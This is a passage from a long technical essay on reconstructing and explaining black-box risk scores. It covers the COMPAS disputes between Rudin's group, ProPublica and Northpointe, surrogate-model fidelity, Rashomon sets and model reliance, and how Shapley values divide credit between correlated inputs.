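| Violence | Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| Violence | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| Violence | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| Violence | Over 48 | 0.026 |

The curve hardly changed when the researchers drew at most 150 people of each age. They ran this test because the data include many more young people than old ones, and a larger sample tends to contain more extreme values, which could have produced the bend. They also found several people of the same age with exactly the same lowest score. This would be expected if the subscales contributed nothing for any of them, since people with different problems would be unlikely to get identical totals. Only someone with access to Northpointe's data can confirm that these people had zeros on the missing items, but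 the evidence for a curved age effect is good.

### Predicting the remainder with and without race

Next, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from every defendant's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history. They used linear regression and three machine-learning methods that are more flexible, and fitted each with and without race as an input. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of a prediction error, in raw score points.

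| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violence, without race | Violence, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, did best on the general score. Every model that used race performed about equally well without it, so Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) pursued the same idea by calculating the most and the least a model could rely on race while still approximating COMPAS well.

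However, a small change in prediction error can hide a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have scores that differ by g points on average, and the other inputs give no information about group membership. Leaving the group out of the model then raises its mean squared error by g²/4. For the boosted trees, the difference in squared error is 0.521² − 0.506² = 0.0154, which corresponds to a g of about 0.25 raw points. If the other inputs do carry information about race, a larger gap is needed to produce the same difference. On the fitted curve, the general score is 0.34 points higher at age 27 than at age 33. The table is therefore compatible with a racial gap about three-quarters as large as that age effect.

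This rough calculation does not show that COMPAS uses race. The gap could come from errors in the criminal history data or from the 22 missing items in the general score, which probably matter a great deal. COMPAS is a computer program and should give the same score for the same inputs, so the best model's remaining error of about half a point comes from missing or incorrect data.

Rudin and colleagues added race partly because they expected it to be highly correlated with the missing subscales. If it were, race should have improved the predictions considerably by standing in for the missing answers, and it did not. This is some evidence against a large effect through schooling, work or drug use. But race is a crude substitute for 22 separate answers, and the test cannot show whether any particular answer raises the scores of Black defendants.

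### Straight lines and age bands

The Duke researchers' main objection to ProPublica changed between versions of their paper. In the preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), they wrote that ProPublica had used "a linear term for age". They called the regression invalid because the true effect of age appeared to be curved.

ProPublica's published results contain one coefficient for defendants under 25 (1.308) and another for those over 45 (−1.356), with everyone in between as the reference group. The model therefore assumed a separate constant effect for each of three age bands, not a straight line. The appendix to the 2020 version of the Duke paper reprints these coefficients, and the main text no longer says that ProPublica assumed a straight line. It objects instead that three broad bands approximate the curve poorly, particularly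 at younger ages.

The revised objection is sound. ProPublica's regression treats a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old as the same age, although the fitted curve gives the younger one almost 0.9 more raw points on the general score. On the violence score, the curve falls by about as much between 18 and 24, which also share a band. If Black defendants are younger than white defendants within the bands, as the medians of 27 and 33 suggest, the regression attributes some of the effect of age to race, the same error as fitting a straight line to a curved age effect.

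It is unclear how much of ProPublica's coefficient of 0.477 this explains. Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on their own version of the data, with 5,759 defendants, but kept the three age bands. Their coefficient for Black defendants was 0.521, slightly higher than ProPublica's. A more direct test would have replaced the bands with the fitted curve, or with a separate term for each year of age. Without that result, the age objection is a good reason to distrust the size of ProPublica's coefficient, but does not show that the coefficient would fall to zero.

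The change also weakens one of the paper's arguments for transparency. Rudin and colleagues attribute ProPublica's error to secrecy, and in their later response to critics they link it to the misleading formula in Northpointe's guide. But someone who trusted that formula would have used a straight line for age, which ProPublica did not do. Even so, if the age curve had been published, ProPublica would not have had to choose age bands.

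### Missing answers and faulty records

ProPublica's regression also lacked the answers on schooling, employment and drug use. If the score gives points for unemployment, and unemployment is more common among Black defendants, the coefficient for race includes some of those points. This is omitted-variable bias when studying how the formula works, but when studying the score's effects, those points are part of the disadvantage to Black defendants, like the effect of the diploma requirement on Black workers in *Griggs*. ProPublica's coefficient mixes this effect with errors from the age bands and the criminal records.

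*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana, Hooker and Lou, 2018) introduced a method that fits two transparent models to the same data. One imitates the risk scores, and the other predicts whether the defendants reoffended. Both are generalized additive models, which give each input its own curve and add the results. Differences between the two models suggest where the score departs from the real pattern of reoffending.

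The researchers also ran a statistical test for missing inputs. If COMPAS uses a fact that helps predict reoffending but is not in the data, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. The test indicated that ProPublica's data probably lacked important inputs. The imitation model's curves for age and race may therefore include part of the effect of those inputs, which limits what the model can show about COMPAS, as Rudin and colleagues also point out.

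ProPublica's reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% had the wrong criminal record attached, usually because of a mistyped name or date of birth. The criminal histories came from one county's court records, so arrests elsewhere could be missing. Rudin and colleagues say that Black defendants tend to have longer criminal histories, so random errors in the count of prior offenses would inflate the coefficient for race even if the analysis modeled the effect of age perfectly.

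Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, identified a different mistake. ProPublica meant to include only people with two full years of follow-up. It applied this rule to people who had not reoffended, but kept those who had, even if their assessment was too recent for two years of follow-up. As a result, the two-year reoffending rate in the data was about 45% instead of 36%. The group rates of 51% and 39% are also too high. The false positive rates changed little, because they involve only people who did not reoffend. Rudin and colleagues avoided the problem in their version of the regression by excluding everyone with less than two years of follow-up.

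The scores may also contain errors. Rudin and colleagues list defendants with long records and very low violence scores, including one with 22 prior arrests and 40 prior charges who scored 1. They suspect that some inputs were wrong or missing. Northpointe warns in its guide that a person with a violent history can score low if they are older and have few other problems, but Rudin and colleagues doubt that this could lower such defendants' scores to 1. If they are right, the formula was correctly applied to bad data in some cases, and comparing those scores with the true facts will not reveal the formula.

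Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, lost a bid for parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He knew which answer was wrong, but without knowing COMPAS's weights he could not show that it had affected his score.

### Northpointe's answer to the reconstruction

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the reply's main points and respond to them.

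Jackson and Mendoza said that the Duke researchers had mistaken a "clearly informal description" of the violence score for a technical one. They said the guide was for practitioners, and that how the model transforms its variables was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the description was an equation, and that the reply seemed to confirm their finding, since transforming age would produce the kind of bend they had seen. They are probably right about the bend, but their reconstruction also relies on the guide for its other assumptions, including that the terms are added together and that only the two ages lower the score. If the guide's formula is informal about age, it may be informal about those as well.

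The second criticism concerned age at first arrest. To check that they had removed the whole effect of age, Rudin and colleagues had predicted the remainder of the general score with and without current age as an input. The boosted trees had an error of 0.507 with age and 0.513 without it, which suggested that little effect of age was left. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that both versions included age at first arrest, which is correlated with current age and could have stood in for it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of this variable and found none, and that according to the guide no subscale combines age at first arrest with criminal history.

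The age curve also combines the effects of current age and age at first arrest, because everyone used to fit it was at their first arrest, when the two ages are equal. Suppose a 40-year-old was first arrested at 16. If the formula gives age at first arrest any weight of its own, subtracting the curve's value at 40 removes too much, and the remainder still contains an age effect. The models could correct for this, since age at first arrest was among their inputs, but the remainder would not be the measure of everything except age that the method aims for.

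Jackson and Mendoza also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the Duke study had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges, so the two counts can differ widely. This correction had the clearest effect. When Rudin and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with arrests, the lower edge of the scores rose more clearly with criminal history. They accepted that someone with cleaner records might be able to recover that part of the formula too. Their earlier finding that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history now looks doubtful. That finding had led them to worry that COMPAS relied on signs of poverty instead.

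The correction from charges to arrests probably strengthens Rudin and colleagues' conclusion about race, because part of the small improvement from adding race may have come from errors that counting charges introduced into criminal history. They did not report rerunning the comparison with and without race using arrests.

In its newer material, the company promises more openness. *Behind-the-Scenes*, an equivant marketing page online by May 2024, presents a revised version called COMPAS-R Core and says that customers wanted a tool whose item weights are "clear and easy to explain", but it does not give the weights. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 report on the original version's use in a New Mexico jail, examines the accuracy and reliability of its scores over four years. Validation of this kind tests how well a score predicts, but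 scores based on quite different inputs can predict equally well.

According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses COMPAS has full access to its risk variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that the people being scored do not have this access, citing the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, in which the company kept the weights behind the defendant's score secret. If Jackson and Mendoza's claim is accurate, an agency could settle much of the dispute about the missing subscales. It could fill in two questionnaires that differed only in the answers about work and schooling, compare the scores, and then check how often Black and white defendants gave each answer.

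## Explanations that match a model's outputs but name the wrong variable

Rudin and colleagues built models that approximated COMPAS scores about equally well with or without race as an input. An analyst could present either model as an explanation of COMPAS, but only one of the explanations would include race.

Imitations of this kind are surrogate models. The usual way to build one, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), is to search a family of simple models for the g that minimizes

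L(g, h) + λ·R(g).

Here h is the model to be explained, L measures how much the outputs of g and h differ, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The expression doesn't refer to the variables that h uses. For the lender who approves on steady income alone, "approve homeowners" is as simple as the true rule and has a fidelity of 95%. If the analyst had perfect income data, the search would still find the true rule. But if 10% of her income records had random errors, "approve people with a recorded steady income" would have a fidelity of only 90%, and the search would choose "approve homeowners" instead.

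### Which cases the fidelity figure covers

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity relative to an input distribution that the analyst chooses, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. The choice of distribution matters a great deal for the home-ownership rule.

| Cases used for the comparison | Fidelity of "approve homeowners" |
|---|---|
| Real applicants | 95% |
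| Invented applicants, with income and ownership set by separate coin flips | 50% |
| Only applicants with a steady income or a home, but not both | 0% |

The income rule has 100% fidelity in every row. The overall figure of 95% does not show the failure in the last row, so an investigator with a log should report fidelity on the cases in that row separately.

Fewer cases separate the two rules as the correlation gets stronger. If income and ownership agreed for 99.9% of applicants, a log of 1,000 decisions would contain an average of one such case, and it could be a clerical error.

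If the two inputs always had the same value, no log of the model's decisions, however long, would show which one the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can then have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong variable. In their proof, the model returns 1 when a forbidden input is zero or more, and the explanation applies the same rule to a permitted input that always has the same value. The model and the explanation therefore agree on everyone in the population. A single query would tell them apart, for example an invented case in which the forbidden input is 1 and the permitted input is −1.

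Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model's computation would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. The proof shows that an explanation can match the model on every real case without equaling it. An explanation that matches the model on every possible input comes much closer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm for "born-again trees", which replaces a large collection of decision trees with the smallest single tree that always gives the same output. Tschantz's test for influence depends only on a model's outputs across all combinations of inputs, so any variable that influences the original's output also influences the new tree's. But the algorithm needs access to the original trees, and the search becomes very slow for large collections.

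A small loss of fidelity can remove the most important part of a model's behavior. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over a simpler model. In several cases, they predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

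### What queries can establish

Matching outputs is only one kind of agreement between a surrogate and its target. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines whether open language models can stand in for closed ones, distinguishes observational, causal and structural agreement. It finds that two models can make similar predictions, or have similar internal mechanisms, without weighting their inputs similarly. It recommends that researchers test for the kind of agreement their conclusions depend on. For a claim about the decision criterion, this means changing inputs and checking whether both models respond the same way.

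Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had an implausible jump at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

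GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited all 32 models three times each. It could run code that returned a model's predictions for any inputs, but it could not see the models' internals, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on models that had one. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to expect. They also gave GPT-6 Astra direct access to the weights of two neural networks, which made little difference. The surrogates it wrote accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs when it had the weights and 94.7% when it did not.

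The language model also reported many problems that were minor or not real. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something that was present but too small to count, such as a tiny step in a tree-based model. But 15% of the 1,089 described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An auditor should therefore run further queries on the variable a report names before accepting the report.

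These results come from models with 25 named inputs, and the affected subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients. A flaw that affected one patient in 10,000 would probably be much harder to find. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, so a doctor could not have read one as a simple statement of the criterion.

### Rashomon sets and model reliance

An investigator who has only a log needs to know which other explanations fit it almost as well as the one she has found. The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models f in a chosen class for which

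error(f) ≤ error(reference model) + ε.

The reference model is a good model chosen in advance, and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. If the class contains only the lender's income rule and the home-ownership rule, and the income rule is the reference, a tolerance of 5 percentage points includes both rules, but a tolerance of 4 points excludes the home-ownership rule.

Researchers use Rashomon sets of models that predict events, such as a new arrest, and of models that imitate another model. Only a set of imitations can show which variables the imitated model might use. A set of models that predict arrests shows which variables are useful for predicting arrests, but COMPAS may use different ones.

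Fisher and colleagues measure how much each model in the set depends on a variable by scrambling that variable across people. Each person gets someone else's value, and everything else stays the same. Model reliance is

MR = (error after scrambling) / (original error).

A value of 1 means scrambling makes no difference, and a value of 2 means it doubles the error. The home-ownership rule originally mispredicts 5% of the lender's decisions. Scrambling home ownership raises this error to 50%, so the rule's reliance on home ownership is 10. Its reliance on income is 1.

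The income rule makes no errors, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero. Fisher and colleagues also give a version that subtracts the original error instead of dividing by it, so zero means no reliance. On that version, the income rule has a reliance of 0.5 on income and 0 on ownership, while the home-ownership rule has 0 on income and 0.45 on ownership.

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a variable among all the models in the Rashomon set. With a tolerance of 5 points, reliance on home ownership runs from 0 to 0.45 and reliance on income runs from 0 to 0.5. At that tolerance, the log fits a lender who ignores ownership and, almost as well, a lender who uses only ownership. With a tolerance of 4 points, only the income rule remains, and each range shrinks to a single value. With query access, the investigator could instead compare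 the rules on invented applicants, and a rule that got half of them wrong would fall outside any sensible tolerance.

Scrambling can produce unrealistic people, such as a newborn with a long criminal record. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose a conditional version, which swaps values only between people who match on the other variables. It measures how much a model depends on information that the other variables do not provide, which can be misleading about the criterion the model uses. Among applicants with a steady income, 95% own a home both before and after the swap, so the home-ownership rule still has an error of 5%. Its conditional reliance on home ownership is therefore 1, which means no reliance, even though home ownership is the only variable it uses.

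### Finding the lowest and highest reliance

A Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, so an analyst usually cannot check them one by one. Fisher and colleagues find the limits indirectly. Let e be a model's original error, s its error after scrambling, and E the largest original error allowed in the set. To find a lower limit, the analyst picks a number γ and searches for the model that minimizes

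γ·e + s.

If the minimum is h, then every model in the class satisfies s ≥ h − γ·e. Dividing both sides by e gives

s/e ≥ h/e − γ ≥ h/E − γ.

The last step holds when h is not negative, because e is at most E. Reliance is s/e, so no model in the set can have a reliance below h/E − γ. This lower limit depends on γ, and a binary search finds the γ that makes it highest. When γ is zero or more, each step of the search amounts to fitting a model to a larger data set that mixes real and scrambled records.

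The highest reliance is harder to find because the search must favor models that predict poorly on scrambled data. Fisher and colleagues give workable ways to find it for linear models and for kernel regression, a flexible method that bases predictions on similar cases, but they leave neural networks as an open problem.

### The range for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to 3,373 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data from Broward County. They used kernel regression to imitate the COMPAS violence score from five variables, with 500 defendants to set up the models and the other 2,873 to measure reliance. The Rashomon set included models with up to about 10% more squared error than the reference model. They scrambled race and sex together and, separately, the other three variables together.

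| Variables scrambled | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good imitations | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offenses and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

At least one good imitation of the score ignores race and sex, while in another, scrambling them raises the error by 56%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that these two variables play between no role and a modest role in the score, and that the other three matter more. The ranges of importance for the two groups of variables do not overlap, which supports the comparison, although their confidence intervals overlap slightly. When the researchers refitted the model without race and sex, its error on new defendants fell by 6%, so a model can imitate the score without them.

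The result does not give a figure for race alone. It also describes models that imitate COMPAS, so applying it to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one model in the Rashomon set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. That assumption cannot be confirmed from these records, because they lack most of the questionnaire answers behind the score.

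Fisher and colleagues ran simulations in which the class of models had the wrong functional form. Their intervals contained the true reliance as often as intended when the mismatch was moderate, but not when it was large. More data generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

If the published COMPAS formula, which omits race, is complete, the model's reliance on race in the strict sense is exactly 1. The range from 1.00 to 1.56 is then useful mainly as a limit on how much information about race and sex reaches the score indirectly.

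### How correlated variables replace one another

Separate ranges of reliance for each variable do not show that good models often rely on one variable instead of another. Suppose a score exactly equals x1, x2 has a correlation of 0.95 with x1, and both variables have a variance of 1. An analyst could imitate the score with a weighted average of x1 and x2. The table uses squared error and measures reliance as a difference.

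| Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error, as a share of the score's variance | Reliance on x1 | Reliance on x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 1.90 |

An analyst who accepted up to 10% error would have to keep all three, though the score uses only x1. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) plot every good model as a point, with one axis per variable showing how much the model relies on it. If the resulting cloud slopes downward between two variables, models that rely less on one tend to rely more on the other.

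Dong and Rudin used records of 7,214 Broward County defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years. Their inputs were six yes/no facts, including whether the defendant was Black and had any prior offense. Some good models did not rely on race at all. The highest reliance was about 1.05 for race and about 1.13 for prior record, and models that relied heavily on race tended to rely less on prior record. Decision trees showed a similar pattern.

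They present this partly as a response to ProPublica's conclusion about COMPAS, but their models predict reoffending rather than the COMPAS score. The cloud shows that a designer could build an accurate risk score without using race, but it does not show how Northpointe built COMPAS.

More recent work has made it practical to list thousands of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the variable importance ranking from the single best tree with one based on at least 10,000 good trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On one data set, the best tree's ranking had a tau of −0.22, worse than a random order. Using the best 100 trees raised this to 0.64. The best tree did better on several other data sets, with values around 0.7, but an analyst who has looked at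 only one tree can't tell whether its ranking agrees with the ranking from the larger set.

Models with different formulas can still treat people the same way. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. The study built many simple scoring models with similar accuracy but different weights, and they agreed about individual prisoners much more often than in the theoretical worst case. This is reassuring for prisoners, whose ratings depend less on an arbitrary choice of model, but it makes it very hard for an investigator to distinguish models that agree about nearly everyone using only logged decisions.

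The Rashomon sets so far contain only models that use recorded variables. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to variables missing from the data. Suppose the true pattern also depends on a yes/no fact that nobody recorded. Fixing that fact at "yes" and then at "no" gives two rules that use only the recorded variables. If both rules have an error below some limit, the Rashomon set with that limit contains them both. The analyst can therefore allow for the missing fact by enlarging the Rashomon set. A further correction allows for differences between the people for whom the fact is true and everyone else.

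Donnelly and colleagues tried this on 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO. Every near-optimal model relied on the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best model classified 71% of applicants correctly. When the researchers allowed models with 68% accuracy, the set included one that did not use the score. Their calculation shows only that the data do not rule out a replacement for the score, and nobody has yet identified one. They go further when they conclude that other, more understandable features could easily replace it.

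As with the sensitivity analyses for regression, the analyst has to set limits on how much a missing variable could matter. In tests with artificial outcomes, the method's intervals contained the true reliance more often than the 80% target, but the researchers had supplied limits they knew were right.

### Trust in a model described three ways

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether people notice when a high-fidelity explanation names the wrong variables. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students mostly objected to race and gender. They most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

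The researchers then built a model that did the opposite: it used race and gender and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They also prepared three explanations of it, each with a fidelity above 97%. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random, and then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

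| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

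The students' trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, and their written reasons confirmed this. Of the three explanations, the one with the highest fidelity produced the least trust, and the low trust was warranted in this case. Although the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, they evidently still treated the variables in an explanation as the ones the model used.

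With only about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between those figures and the 9% or 10% in the other groups is much too large to be chance. The students were answering a question about a hypothetical deployment, so judges with real cases might be more careful.

The other six students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Their answers were much closer to those of the students who saw the real rules, though six people are too few for a firm conclusion.

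Lakkaraju and Bastani also show mathematically that an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can hide the model's use of a prohibited variable when the permitted variables contain enough information to reconstruct it.

### The case for interpretable models

To avoid these problems, Rudin proposes that people stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models they can read directly. A surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person relying on it usually doesn't know in which cases. Even a surrogate that almost always agrees may use "completely different features". Rudin's example is a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A surrogate could match it fairly well with a rule based on race, which would give a defendant a false reason for the prediction. Rudin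 suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is usually small when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or the number of arrests. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

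Rudin also points to a three-rule model that predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin describes this model as using only age and the number of past crimes, but the rule for the youngest group also uses sex. Anyone who reads the model can see that it uses sex and object, which illustrates Rudin's point.

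A model with fewer inputs also leaves less room for data errors. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 answers, so an error rate of 1% per answer would put at least one error in over half of all questionnaires. That figure overstates the danger to the risk scores, because each score uses only 26 items and two ages. At the same error rate, about a quarter of defendants would have an error in those inputs, compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs.

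Rudin regards commercial interest as the main obstacle, because a company can sell predictions from a secret formula, but nobody would keep paying for three rules short enough to write on an index card.

Some of Rudin's criticism applies more to careless use of surrogates than to surrogates in general. An analyst with query access can test a surrogate on cases where rival rules give different answers, which would expose the home-ownership rule. Liu and Yang's results suggest that this can work for models with a few dozen inputs. But the analyst has to think of the rival rule, or find it by searching a Rashomon set, before she can test it. A defendant or loan applicant who receives only the finished explanation can do neither. Rudin has the stronger argument for decisions about bail or credit, where readable models seem to perform about as well as black-box ones.

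The accuracy claim is weaker for text and images, which are not lists of meaningful variables. Rudin thinks partly interpretable models are possible for images too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts something similar for text by fixing, during training, which concepts a model has and how it assigns credit to them. It also points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes "one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set". Another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside.

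Readable models have this problem too, because a learning algorithm that must keep a model short will often choose one of two correlated inputs and drop the other. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) shows this with artificial data in which the researchers knew the true inputs. Their method for fitting short models recovered nearly all of them, but it selected input 599 in place of input 600. The two were correlated enough to be almost interchangeable, and they had similar importance across the whole set of good models. Someone reading only the best model would have seen exactly which inputs it used, but would have wrongly concluded that input 599, rather than input 600, helped produce the outcome.

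A lender could make the same mistake with a rule learned from past loans. If steady income is what makes people repay, but income records contain more errors than property records, the most accurate short rule may be "approve homeowners". The refusal letter could then truthfully give home ownership as the criterion, but the lender would still be wrong to conclude that buying a home makes someone more likely to repay.

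Liu and Yang found a similar gap between describing a model and learning about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it found in the eight models without planted flaws. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Checking the relationships against the original patient data beforehand raised the share to 33%, but a simple regression scan with the same check reached 30%.

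## How feature attribution divides credit between correlated inputs

Feature attribution methods give each input a number for its share in a model's output. To measure one input's share, an analyst runs the model with that input altered or withheld, and must choose a value to replace it. When inputs are correlated, this choice can determine whether an input that the model never uses gets any credit.

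### Shuffling an input or fixing it

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's error grows when an analyst shuffles one input across people:

importance of input j = average error after shuffling j − average error before.

This is the version of Fisher and colleagues' model reliance that subtracts the original error. When errors were measured against the lender's own decisions, the income rule's reliance was 0.5 on income and 0 on home ownership.

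The restricted version, which shuffles income only among applicants with the same ownership status, gives a much lower figure. Two homeowners drawn at random differ in income with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the same holds for two renters, so the importance of income falls to 0.095. If income and ownership always agreed, it would fall to zero, because income would add no information beyond ownership.

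Measuring a model's errors against real outcomes such as repayments, as analysts often do, can also hide a variable that the model uses. Suppose a model adds points for birth month, which is unrelated to repayment and to the other inputs. Shuffling birth month replaces one set of random points with another, so on average the squared error stays the same and the importance is zero. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) rules out this case by assuming that the model predicts perfectly. Under that assumption, unrestricted shuffling gives an input zero importance only if the model does not depend on it. An investigator looking for the criterion can satisfy the assumption by comparing the model's outputs before and after shuffling.

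Partial dependence sets one input to the same value x for everyone and averages the model's outputs:

PD_j(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(person i's record, with input j set to x).

The lender's average approval rate is 0 when every application shows no steady income and 1 when every application shows a steady income. The rate is 0.5 both when every application shows home ownership and when no application does, equal to P(approve | do(owns)).

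A model can use an input even if its average prediction stays flat when that input changes. Suppose a rule approved only applicants who had both a steady income and a home, or neither. Adding a steady income would turn refusals into approvals for homeowners and approvals into refusals for renters. Half of all applicants own homes, so the average would stay at 0.5. Individual conditional expectation plots, which draw a separate line for each person, would show the two opposite effects.

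### Shapley values

Permutation importance and partial dependence describe a model across many people. Shapley values can explain a single decision. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In an explanation, the inputs are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output. For n inputs, the share of input i is

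φ_i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the values in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in expected output when i is also revealed. With two inputs, each can come first or second, so both weights are 1/2.

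Only Shapley's division of credit has all four properties listed in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). The shares add up to the whole amount. Players who contribute equally to every team get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. When two games are added together, each player's shares are added too. With n inputs, the calculation covers 2^n sets, which soon becomes impractical, so software usually approximates it from a sample of sets.

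A model cannot run on half a record. To compute v(S), the analyst has to fill in the unrevealed inputs, and there are two main ways to do so. Interventional values draw the unrevealed inputs from the population without regard to the revealed ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Conditional values, also called observational values, draw them from people who share the revealed values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

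For an approved applicant with a steady income and a home, the two versions of v(S) differ in only one row.

| Revealed inputs | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Home ownership | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional values are:

- Income: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Home ownership: ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

The conditional values are:

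- Income: ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.275
- Home ownership: ½(0.95 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.225

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this approval and the average approval rate. But the conditional values give 45% of the credit to an input that is not in the lender's formula.

### Which values describe the model

SHAP, the software that made Shapley values popular in machine learning, added to the confusion between conditional and interventional Shapley values. Its 2017 paper defined conditional values, but these are hard to compute, so its general-purpose method approximated them with interventional values by assuming that the inputs were independent. Researchers later disagreed about whether this approximation was an error.

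Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the definition was wrong and that the shortcut should replace it. They distinguish a fact about a person from the entry that goes into the algorithm. However income and ownership affect each other in the world, the entries cause the output, and an analyst can change one entry without changing the others. Interventional values describe the effect of such a change. In their example, which is the lender's case with perfect correlation, a model copies one yes/no input and ignores a second that always matches it. When both inputs are "yes", the conditional value of the ignored input is 0.25, half of the total.

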